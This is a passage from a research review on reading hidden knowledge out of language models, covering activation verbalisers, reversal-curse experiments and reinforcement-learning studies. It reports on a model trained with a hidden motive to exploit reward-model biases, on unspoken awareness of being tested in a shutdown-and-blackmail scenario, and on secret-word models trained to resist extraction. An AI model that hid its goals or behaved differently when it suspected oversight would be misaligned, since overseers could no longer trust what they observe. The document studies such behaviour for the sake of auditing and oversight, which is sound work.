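variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

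Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30 per cent of what it would be if the reconstructor always returned h̄.

At first the copies can't do either job. The verbaliser has never received a middle-layer activation as input, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut off ordinary texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the information a language model would need to represent at each cut. The verbaliser learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This initial training brings the variance explained to about 0.3–0.4.

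The next stage uses no summaries. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each description back into an activation. Training then makes the verbaliser more likely to produce the descriptions that gave the smallest reconstruction errors. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. The finished tools reach 0.6–0.8.

The loss doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable. The two models could therefore develop a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score went up. To check the finished tools, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on what the sentences mean.

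### Editing a description to change the model's behaviour

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the descriptions, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activation at that position.

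The edit worked about half the time, with the second line ending in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other attempts produced odd fragments. The edit may have failed because the plan for the rhyme sits partly in other layers or positions, or because the reconstruction is too rough.

Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the change may only have made the model more likely to say "mouse". Another experiment avoids this problem because its edit contained no number for the model to repeat. The user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, odd numbers became much more common. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and it didn't appear when the researchers tried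 the public version of the model.

### Finding a cause that nobody had thought of

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Korean or another language. In one case, the descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well in advance and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

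The model seemed to have inferred from slight cues that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is good evidence that the descriptions were roughly right, and it is hard to think what question anyone would have asked an oracle to find the same problem.

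Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had been trained on documents about the supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and had learned to exploit those biases. This led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor that could read the descriptions, but not the training data, found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent without the descriptions. Verbalisers for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

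### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Developers test how models behave when given a chance to do harm. A model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would, and it may not mention that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and in one transcript its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

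To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random positions from each transcript and had another model check the 50 descriptions for references to a test. A transcript counted as aware if at least one description contained such a reference. For Opus 4.6, this was true of 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding, 26 per cent from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and less than 1 per cent from ordinary conversations with users. In 7 of the 16 tests they examined, more than 5 per cent of transcripts counted as aware although the model never said it suspected a test.

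The checking model assesses 50 descriptions per transcript, so if it wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5 per cent of transcripts would count as aware. The real error rate seems to be no higher than that, since the model flagged two of the 50 ordinary coding sessions used as controls, both about designing tests.

Nobody can look up what a model believes, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect the belief. They rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, and the model's measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same in every one, though several of the differences could be noise. In six tests they also added an activation pattern for "being tested", which raised measured awareness each time, and subtracting the pattern lowered it. The pattern result mainly shows that the verbaliser can read the pattern. The prompt result is better evidence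 about the model, because only the prompts changed.

The measure also misses cases. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions mentioned this suspicion, and even descriptions from positions next to such a remark left it out. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, but 26 per cent doesn't mean the model assigned a 26 per cent probability to being tested.

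The examiner could also ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might work this out from the whole transcript only when asked, and that a deceptive model might lie.

### What it costs

Training an oracle takes fairly little compute. It took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3 8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B. For an autoencoder on Gemma 3 27B, the second stage of training alone took 576 GPU-hours (a day and a half on 16 GPUs) and raised the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71.

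Using an autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, since each description runs to about 500 tokens. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This works well for information present throughout the stretch. When a model had made up a result, descriptions of wider averages revealed the fabrication more often, until the averages extended beyond the made-up passage. But averaging obscured a secret word that showed up mainly at one position.

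Balasubramanian and Feizi used a method that requires no training. They stored 26 million activations from ordinary documents, along with the surrounding text, and had a language model look up the stored activations most similar to a new one. The method found 73 per cent of the secret words, compared with 80 per cent for the oracle, and identified the user's gender 94 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the oracle. They suspect that an oracle works largely like a compressed version of such a database.

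### Invented details

A description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Such inventions are common and don't become rarer with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text and found that general themes were more often right than names or quotations. Given a passage about Korean history, for example, the verbaliser correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough to check individual claims this way.

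They advise reading descriptions for recurring themes, comparing them with the original text, and confirming anything important by another method. But nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning against the text.

Oracles have similar problems. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found about half of one oracle's answers too vague or generic to be very useful. When they asked it to predict the results of arithmetic problems, it kept answering 10 and 12, even when the right answer was −8369. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data modestly reduced both vague and made-up answers.

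Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem is the training goal. A good reconstruction shows that a description is enough to identify the activation, but the description can still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a library shelf mark is enough to find the right book even though it gives no information about the contents.

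*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a version of this point. Suppose the verbaliser always swapped the words "reward" and "penalty", and the reconstructor always swapped them back. The score would be the same, but readers would be misled. Paraphrasing wouldn't reveal the swap, because a paraphrase keeps the wrong meaning. Editing experiments can reveal it. Changing "reward" to "penalty" made Opus 4.6 give more odd numbers, so the words had their ordinary meaning, at least in that case.

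Denamganaï also tested how much a reader learns from the descriptions. For each conversation, a language model wrote one true account and several false ones that differed from it in one or two claims. Other models then ranked the accounts. A score of 0 meant the rankings were no better than those made with unrelated evidence, and 100 meant they were perfect. Rankings based on the descriptions scored 12 for Qwen2.5 7B and about 25 for Gemma 3 12B, while rankings based on the conversation itself scored 92 to 100. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which of several different conversations an activation came from. This fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' advice to trust themes over details.

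Bazzani and Mossing tried to make the descriptions more truthful. In a short final phase of training, they used another model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, but longer training with this reward made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. A reward for sticking to the evidence raised the score by changing which sentences were counted, but the descriptions were no better supported.

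### Whose knowledge the description contains

Even a true description may reveal nothing about the target. The verbaliser might recover the input text from the activations and answer from that, or it might answer from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older verbalisers, one trained to answer questions and one untrained. The questions were of a kind that earlier studies had used, such as which currency a country has. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the same model read the text and never saw the activations:

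| What answered the questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbaliser | 64% | 61% |
| Untrained verbaliser | 38% | 27% |
| Ordinary copy with only the text | 64% | 68% |

Success on these questions is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser extracts anything from the activations beyond the input text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to rebuild that text from the activations, and answers based on the rebuilt text were often about as good as the verbalisers'.

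They then taught the target model facts about invented people. When the names suggested the facts, as a Portuguese name suggests Brazil or Portugal, the trained verbaliser named the right country 72 per cent of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3 per cent of the time, and when they invented the countries and foods too, it was never right. In the opposite experiment, they taught only the verbaliser about the people. It still gave the facts 12 to 45 per cent of the time when reading a target that had never encountered them. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but only the verbaliser knew the invented words to guess from.

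Karvonen and colleagues knew an early version of this critique and designed their biography test partly in reply. They too shuffled the facts, so an oracle couldn't infer a person's favourite food from the name. The oracle's result of 14 per cent suggests that broader training lets a verbaliser read a little of the information held only in the target.

Jakkli and colleagues looked for the same weakness in newer oracles. They found 54 short phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that a model had written both when it had all the information for a problem and when some was missing. The activations differed between the two cases even though the words were the same. The oracle's verdict was the same for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing. It did detect when the researchers had slightly altered the target's activations to make it talk like a pirate,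 before the change was visible in the text. The oracle therefore picks up some information beyond the words, but not reliably.

Li and colleagues recommend testing verbalisers on facts that only the target knows, or on questions that the target and the verbaliser would answer differently. Every such test should also include a model that sees only the text. Like the controls for probes, that comparison shows how much the examiner could have learned without the activations.

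### Blind spots

Training a verbaliser on a model's own activations can make it worse at revealing what that model hides, although one would expect it to help. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) used versions of Qwen3 8B that each hid one of five words, and trained verbalisers on the activations of different versions. In the clearest case, a verbaliser trained on the original model named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for verbalisers trained on a model that hid a different word and 35 per cent for those trained on a model that hid the same word.

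The word was still encoded in these oracles' activations, where a probe could usually identify it, and undoing the training in a few middle layers partly restored the right answer. A plausible explanation is that the oracles learned to ignore the hidden word because it was present in nearly every training example, whatever the question. The differences were smaller for models that had also learned to refuse attempts to extract the word, and all the oracles were less accurate on these models.

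If a verbaliser's output omits some piece of knowledge, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, and comparing verbalisers with different training is a sensible check. Such omissions don't always occur. The autoencoder that helped find the hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5 started as a copy of that model, and its output still included the motive.

### Knowledge that nobody planted

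Most of these tests use planted facts so that researchers know the right answer. If a verbaliser names a fact that appears neither in the text nor in its own training data, it must have read the fact from the activations, which shows that the method can recover hidden knowledge.

Recovering a planted secret doesn't show how often the method would recover knowledge from a model's ordinary training. Researchers usually plant the secret through brief training on one narrow subject, which can leave unusually clear traces. In the first version of their benchmark, Cywiński and colleagues trained two kinds of model without any unrelated conversations, and reading the activations of the secret-word models then worked unrealistically well. The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for. Failures are just as hard to generalise from, because these models had learned to suppress the secret, whereas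 nobody trained Claude to hide how it adds.

Bazzani and Mossing tested knowledge that nobody had planted in the model. They gave Qwen3 8B blog posts, extracts from old books and English essays, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. Such information can help a model predict text, but training as an assistant probably never taught Qwen to report it. They worded each question 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of 4 to 8 of its own activations than from the text itself.

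The verbaliser's only input is activations, so the information must have been in them. But its long training may have made it better than Qwen at drawing conclusions from them, and the test doesn't show that Qwen uses the information. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so these questions no longer test for hidden knowledge in a model that strong.

All the test results improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but after that the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Details that matter to an examiner may contribute little to the reconstruction, so training replaces them with something that contributes more.

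Bazzani and Mossing's results hardly improved on one test, whatever they changed. The test was to determine whether a misleading mark next to a wrong option had caused the model's answer, which they could check by removing the mark and asking again. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the mark. Denamganaï's results for a similar test on two other models point to a different explanation. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether a hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

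## Retraining the model so that the knowledge comes out

Probes and verbalisers leave the model unchanged. Retraining directly tests whether a barrier to accessing knowledge is temporary, though a success counts only if the training uncovered knowledge the model already had rather than adding it.

### The reversal curse

Two experiments from 2023 showed that a model's ability to recall a fact depends heavily on the form in which it first learns that fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on facts about invented people. Some facts always began with the description, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others always began with the name. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order.

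When a question gave the description and asked for the name, the model was right 96.7 per cent of the time if the description had also come first in training, but never if the name had come first. More attempts would hardly have helped, because the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Using larger models, adding more paraphrases and training on other facts in both orders made no difference. Yet a model can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt.

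Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, since they didn't know how often each order appeared in its training text. WikiProfile showed that the effect is now mild in frontier models.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the failure to training on "A is B", which rewards the model for predicting B after A but never for predicting A after B. One remedy, described by Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, is to train on every text both forwards and backwards, without reversing the words within names. This made models much better at recalling facts in reverse, but doubled the amount of training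 text.

Another remedy is to hide words in the training text and have the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities from near zero to 45 per cent. But accuracy was zero when they never hid the name the reversed question asks for. Inside the model, a fact and its reverse were no more closely related than two unrelated facts, at least by the linear measures they tried, so the training seems to have stored the reversed fact as a separate entry.

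In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data, rather than reversed facts. These sentences contain no information about Alice's husband. A model with a billion parameters then answered up to 50 per cent of reversed questions, compared with almost none before. They also proved that the method works for a one-layer transformer, assuming that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". The method also allows sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which give practice in the reversed relation without naming the husband.

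### Facts that later training could not extract

In the other 2023 experiment, part of the series *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half. The training data had included biographies of this second half, but no questions about them.

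| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person | 9.7% |
| Five per person, in different wordings but the same order | 41% |
| One wording per person, with its sentences in five orders | 70% |
| Five per person, in different wordings and orders | 96.6% |
| One per person, mixed with the questions from the start | 86.6% |

Models trained on one biography per person could recite the text almost perfectly, but later training on questions extracted little of the knowledge in it. A larger model trained on every biography 1,350 times did no better.

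Probes showed why. In a model that had seen only one wording, a probe placed just after the person's name could hardly identify the employer. Probes succeeded only when placed immediately before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta", and a question that gives only the name leaves out the other details. After training on five varied biographies of each person, a probe could read nearly all six facts as soon as the name appeared. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses similar biographies, also found varied wording essential.

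The employer was therefore available in Tulving and Pearlstone's sense, and the model could recall it when prompted with the original passage. WikiProfile would count such a fact as encoded. One kind of retraining failed, but others might still work, and a later experiment had more success with facts learned by rote.

In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had models memorise pairs of invented names with a meaningless symbol between them. They then trained the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Training Qwen2.5 1.5B on one wording of the question for 50 of the 100 pairs of each kind raised its average accuracy from 36 to 76 per cent. For pairs of books and authors, a single example was enough to reach about 75 per cent on new wordings.

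The two results may be compatible. In Wu and colleagues' pairs, only a symbol separated the two names, so the model could attach the answer directly to the name in the question. In the biographies, the birth date came right after the name, and later training extracted it better than any other fact, at 33 per cent. Wu and colleagues' models had also been trained on a lot of ordinary text beforehand, which may have helped.

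### Telling whether training revealed or installed the knowledge

An examiner who retrains a model needs evidence that the model already had the answers before retraining. The most basic check is to test only facts that are not in the retraining data and don't follow from it. Dividing the invented people into two halves did this. Masked training on reversed facts fails the check because the model practises producing the names that are the correct answers on the test.

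Using very few examples also helps show that the model already had the knowledge. An example that gives the author of one book can't teach the model who wrote 99 others, so when training on it lets the model name most of those writers, the model must have stored their names already. Wu and colleagues also asked unrelated questions about the same names. The probability of the memorised answers did not rise, so the model had learned what the symbol meant and wasn't just producing the second name in a pair whenever it saw the first.

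A further check is to give the same retraining to a model that never saw the facts. Its score measures how well a model can do with only guessing and the retraining data. In the biographies, for instance, many employers are based in New York. A model that had read only the questions and answers could learn to reply "New York" whenever asked where someone works, and it would often be right.

Mixing the questions with the biographies from the start is harder to classify. The model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about people in the test half, so it must have used their biographies. But the training questions could have influenced how it stored those biographies, because it learned from both at the same time. The result therefore suggests a way to make knowledge accessible in future models, but is little help with models already trained.

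### Information learned for one purpose and needed for another

In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues connect the reversal curse to experiments on rats from 1929. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty walked past food and water in a maze. When they returned hungry, they went straight to the food. Psychologists call this latent learning, learning something that the present task doesn't require but a later one might. Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability when they learn through their weights.

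One test used 4,096 codes, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others. Some training documents gave the table for a code, and others showed messages encoded with a code. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the table but never in an encoded message. The trained model could recite the table, and it could encode those symbols if the table was in its prompt. Without it, the model got almost none of them right.

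When the researchers put the relevant training document back into the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, the model did very well on both the codes and a set of reversed facts. The improvement was smaller in mazes where the model had to find objects it had passed but never had to reach. The researchers chose the relevant document themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how a system would find it. The model also had to learn how to use such documents. When its training included no texts that stated a fact and used it in the same passage, it answered only about 12 per cent of the reversed questions correctly, even with the right document in the prompt.

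A model may also answer correctly without the document if other associations point to the answer. For example, if nearly every bird in the training text has wings, the model can infer that an eagle has them. A test of latent learning has to remove such cues.

### Paying during training or at each question

Developers can write out reversed and combined facts in the training text, which takes extra computation once, or leave the text unchanged and have the model do the extra work each time someone asks a question. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two approaches using Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been taught facts about invented categories. One version learned from extra sentences that spelled out inferences from the facts. Another learned to think through what it knew before answering. It was trained with reinforcement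 learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely.

The important comparison used a second set of facts, which the researchers had left out of both the extra sentences and the reinforcement learning. On this set, the extra sentences gave no measurable benefit, while thinking helped about as much as it did on the first set. On two-step inferences from the first set, thinking worked almost as well as having the whole training text in the prompt. If the model mentioned facts from the second set in its thoughts and then received a reward, it would be training on them. To prevent this, the researchers gave the two sets different prompt prefixes, which kept the model's thoughts on one set at a time.

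| Method | When the work happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reversed or combined facts to the training text | Once, during training | Knowing which questions will matter |
| Putting the source text in the prompt | At every question | Finding the right document |
| Training the model to think through what it knows | During training and at every question | Being able to recall the separate facts |

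Adding text makes the most sense for facts that many people will ask about in predictable ways. For rare or unexpected questions, it would waste most of the effort.

Direct reversals remained difficult even with thinking, and accuracy on the first attempt was low. When asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, the model recalled one invented person after another and checked whether each description fitted. This search avoids reversing the fact, but it works only if the model comes up with the right name and recalls that person's description correctly. The test had only 120 names, and the same search through everyone a model has read about would take far longer.

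### Training models to describe their own computations

Retraining might also improve what a model reports about its own processing, such as how it adds. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used experiments on a model to find the right answers, then trained models to give them. In one task, they gave Qwen3 8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: B" and checked whether its answer changed when they removed the hint. In another, they replaced some of its activations with those from a different sentence and recorded what it said. They then asked trained and untrained models to predict the results:

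| Model making the predictions about Qwen3 8B | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of Qwen3 8B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3 8B without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Without the training, Qwen predicted that the hint would matter in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although it mattered in about half.

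The test used new questions, so the models could not have memorised the results. The same training worked better for Qwen than for Llama, which suggests that Qwen already had something useful for predicting its own behaviour. A copy of Qwen could answer the question without the hint, and its answer would probably match the original's, so this advantage need not involve an ability to observe its own processing.

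A third task also suggests that being similar to the model under study matters more than being the same model. Li and colleagues trained models to describe what kinds of text activate particular patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 77 out of 100, about the same as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 76. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored between 64 and 74, depending on how the researchers converted the activations into a form it could take as input.

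Such training takes fairly few examples. With less than 1 per cent of the available patterns, the copy of Llama 3.1 8B reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final performance, depending on the measure. But the trained copy describes the original model rather than itself, and other methods must first supply the answers it learns from. None of the tasks required it to explain a procedure with several steps, like Claude's two paths for addition. Li and colleagues recommend checking important explanations with more rigorous methods.

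### Cross-entropy games

Hongler and colleagues, who defined implicit knowledge in terms of a model's probabilities, propose using those probabilities to improve what the model writes. A model is often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, and their method relies on this. In a cross-entropy game, a player writes text and a judge, also a language model, scores it using the probabilities the judge assigns. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of a text's probability, so less probable text has higher cross-entropy.

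One such game teaches a model to summarise without examples of good summaries. The player reads a text and writes a short passage without copying its words. The reward increases with the probability that the judge assigns to the original text after reading the passage. If the cross-entropy of a news report is 200 bits on its own and 150 bits after the player's summary, the summary has saved 50 bits. Training makes the player more likely to write summaries that save more.

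Hongler and colleagues want a program to invent these games and choose which to use next. It would score each game by

O = (q·d + b·p) ÷ l

Here q measures how much the game helps with earlier games, d how much it teaches that those games didn't, b how much it improves performance on outside tests, and l the length of the game's code. The factor p sets the weight of the outside tests. The paper derives the formula from assumptions about what a consistent score should look like. It postulates, but does not show, that such games could teach whatever other training can teach.

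A player might also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Hongler and colleagues suggest capping the penalty for very improbable tokens, because those probabilities are unreliable. They also expect the selection process to drop games that are easy to cheat at, since these would teach little that helps elsewhere.

Whether a game reveals knowledge the player already had or adds new knowledge depends on the judge. When the judge is a copy of the player, the reward draws on information the player already had, but some of what the player learns from a stronger judge may be new to it.

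### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Models are usually trained to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training brings out abilities the base model already had or adds new ones. Much of the debate goes back to a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues, which found that trained models do better on a single attempt, but that base models overtake them when both have hundreds of attempts.

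Later work has found the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3 14B's success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model had failed before training but solved afterwards. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5 per cent.

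In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced most of the gain from reinforcement learning to a small share of tokens. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. The researchers let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones. This affected about 4 per cent of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent. Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone raised accuracy to 13.2 per cent.

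The base model could therefore carry out most of each solution once something steered it at a few points, but it didn't make the choices at those points itself. When the researchers used the base model's own preferred token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening word, accuracy reached only 14.7 per cent. One could call making those choices a new ability, although they make up a small part of the text.

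Some apparent gains from training come from the limit on answer length. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from, and split each gain into finishing within the limit, being right more often, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The last part added at most 2.1 points on each of four sets of maths and physics problems. When the limit was tight, most of the change came from finishing within it. On one group of problems, with about 4,000 tokens, a trained model scored 68 per cent and its starting model 44 per cent. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting model reached 80 per cent.

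All 20 starting models had already learned to produce long chains of reasoning, so Yang's comparison doesn't show how that ability arises. The biggest of them had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest existing models have. The results also may not hold when training runs much longer.

There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. Yang cites a 2025 report that prolonged training increased the number of problems a model could solve, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that sustained training modestly improved reasoning, in addition to the larger effect of learning the expected answer format. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard training tends to stay within the base model's range because it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem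 fails. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training tasks, can overcome this limit. This is plausible because success on easier problems may make a first success on harder ones more likely. A long run could then reach solutions that the base model would practically never have found.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could not solve the problem in any number of attempts. This seems too strict, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, so it would eventually write almost any solution by chance. But eight attempts are too few to show that a solution is out of reach. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one in ten, the base model could already produce the answer, but a user limited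 to a hundred attempts gains an ability they didn't have before.

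## Deciding whether the knowledge is out of reach in principle

An examiner may try everything from rephrasing the question to retraining the model and still have no answer. Each of these methods can miss knowledge that is there, so their failure alone doesn't prove that the knowledge is out of reach. But in five situations further attempts with these methods would not help, and each situation needs its own test.

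| Why nothing comes out | Test |
|---|---|
| The system has no separate stored item to retrieve | Look for a part that controls only this behaviour, then change the system's surroundings and see whether the behaviour continues |
| Training lost the information | Supply the original context, and compare the model with one that never saw the fact |
| Extraction takes too much computation | State the exact question, look for a hardness proof, and time the best method on larger and larger networks |
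| People lack the concept | Check whether a program can use the representation to make predictions that people can't make from any description |
| Nobody can check the answer | Try the method on questions whose answers can be established some other way |

### There may be no stored item

The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard a programmer criticise a rival's chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark is useful to opponents, who can count on chasing the program's queen around the board. Yet according to Dennett, nothing written in the program means anything like "I should get my queen out early".

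In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asks where this information could be. One possibility is that the program has a general rule to bring out its highest-rated piece, and so writes down the goal of moving the queen while it runs. An examiner would find that goal by recording the running program, but not by reading the code alone. Cummins sets this possibility aside and describes three cases in which no such goal ever appears.

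The information may lie in the order in which the program does things. A chess program might consider its weakest pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring rewards aggression, few opening moves with other pieces will score well enough, and the program will turn to the queen too soon. A program that diagnoses faulty circuits may likewise check the capacitors only after verifying that the power supply works. Once it reaches the capacitors, its position in the sequence carries the information that the power supply is fine, even though the program hasn't recorded this anywhere.

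The information may also lie partly in the program's surroundings. The program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents might exploit them to draw out its queen. Cummins compares this to directions that consist only of left and right turns and numbers of houses to pass. Someone with such directions to two people's homes couldn't tell whether both people live at the same address without following both sets or tracing them on a map.

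Finally, the program may contain the instruction to move the queen early and simply execute it. Cummins argues that the program still doesn't know or believe the rule, any more than a rubber band knows that it should stretch when pulled. It can't use the rule as a premise in reasoning, and no evidence could lead it to revise the rule.

Vision offers a similar case. A moving flat image fits many three-dimensional shapes. David Marr, who studied vision as a form of computation, explained how the visual system could settle on one of them by assuming that the moving object is rigid. A program that works this way may contain only equations that hold for rigid objects, with no statement that objects are rigid. When the program is given something that bends, it reports the wrong shape or none, which reveals the assumption.

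Experiments can distinguish these cases. If the queen stays on its starting square against opponents who don't chase it, the habit depends partly on how opponents play. If changing the search order ends the habit, the order caused it. If the information is a stored item, changing that item should change several uses of the information. For example, swapping Spanish for French inside Claude changed the author, the greeting and the currency it named.

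Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of adding may exist only as instructions that it executes. In that case, the model has no description of the method, so asking again won't retrieve one. Researchers could still trace the computation or train the model further.

### Training may have lost the information

If training with a fact and training without it would have produced exactly the same weights, the weights contain no information about that fact. No decoder could recover it from them, however much computation it used.

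A language model certainly loses some of the information in its training text. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights of 16 bits each, or 128 billion bits in total. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. If each token added even one bit that the rest of the text didn't already supply, the text would contain over a hundred times as much information as the weights can hold. Most of the detail must therefore be gone, though we can't tell from this arithmetic which details.

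The easiest test for a single fact is WikiProfile's, which prompts the model with the original passage. If the model fails, training it on a few related examples, as in the rote learning experiments, can help rule out weak storage.

A stronger test is to train a second model on the same text with every document that contains the fact removed, then look for any difference in how the two models handle questions about it. This requires a full training run and access to the training text, so it is realistic mainly for small models. A result of no difference would also apply only to the decoders the examiner tried.

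A fact that one model has lost may still be in the training text, where a search could find it.

### Extraction may take too much computation

Researchers have proved that some questions about neural networks are hard to answer in general, even with all the weights. The implications of each proof depend on the exact question it addresses.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied questions about why a model made a particular decision. Suppose a model accepts or rejects loan applications, each consisting of 100 yes-or-no answers. A rejected applicant might want to know any of the following:

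| Question | Decision tree | One-layer network | Network with several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k answers reverse the decision? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular answers settle the decision, whatever the others are? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k answers that settles it? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
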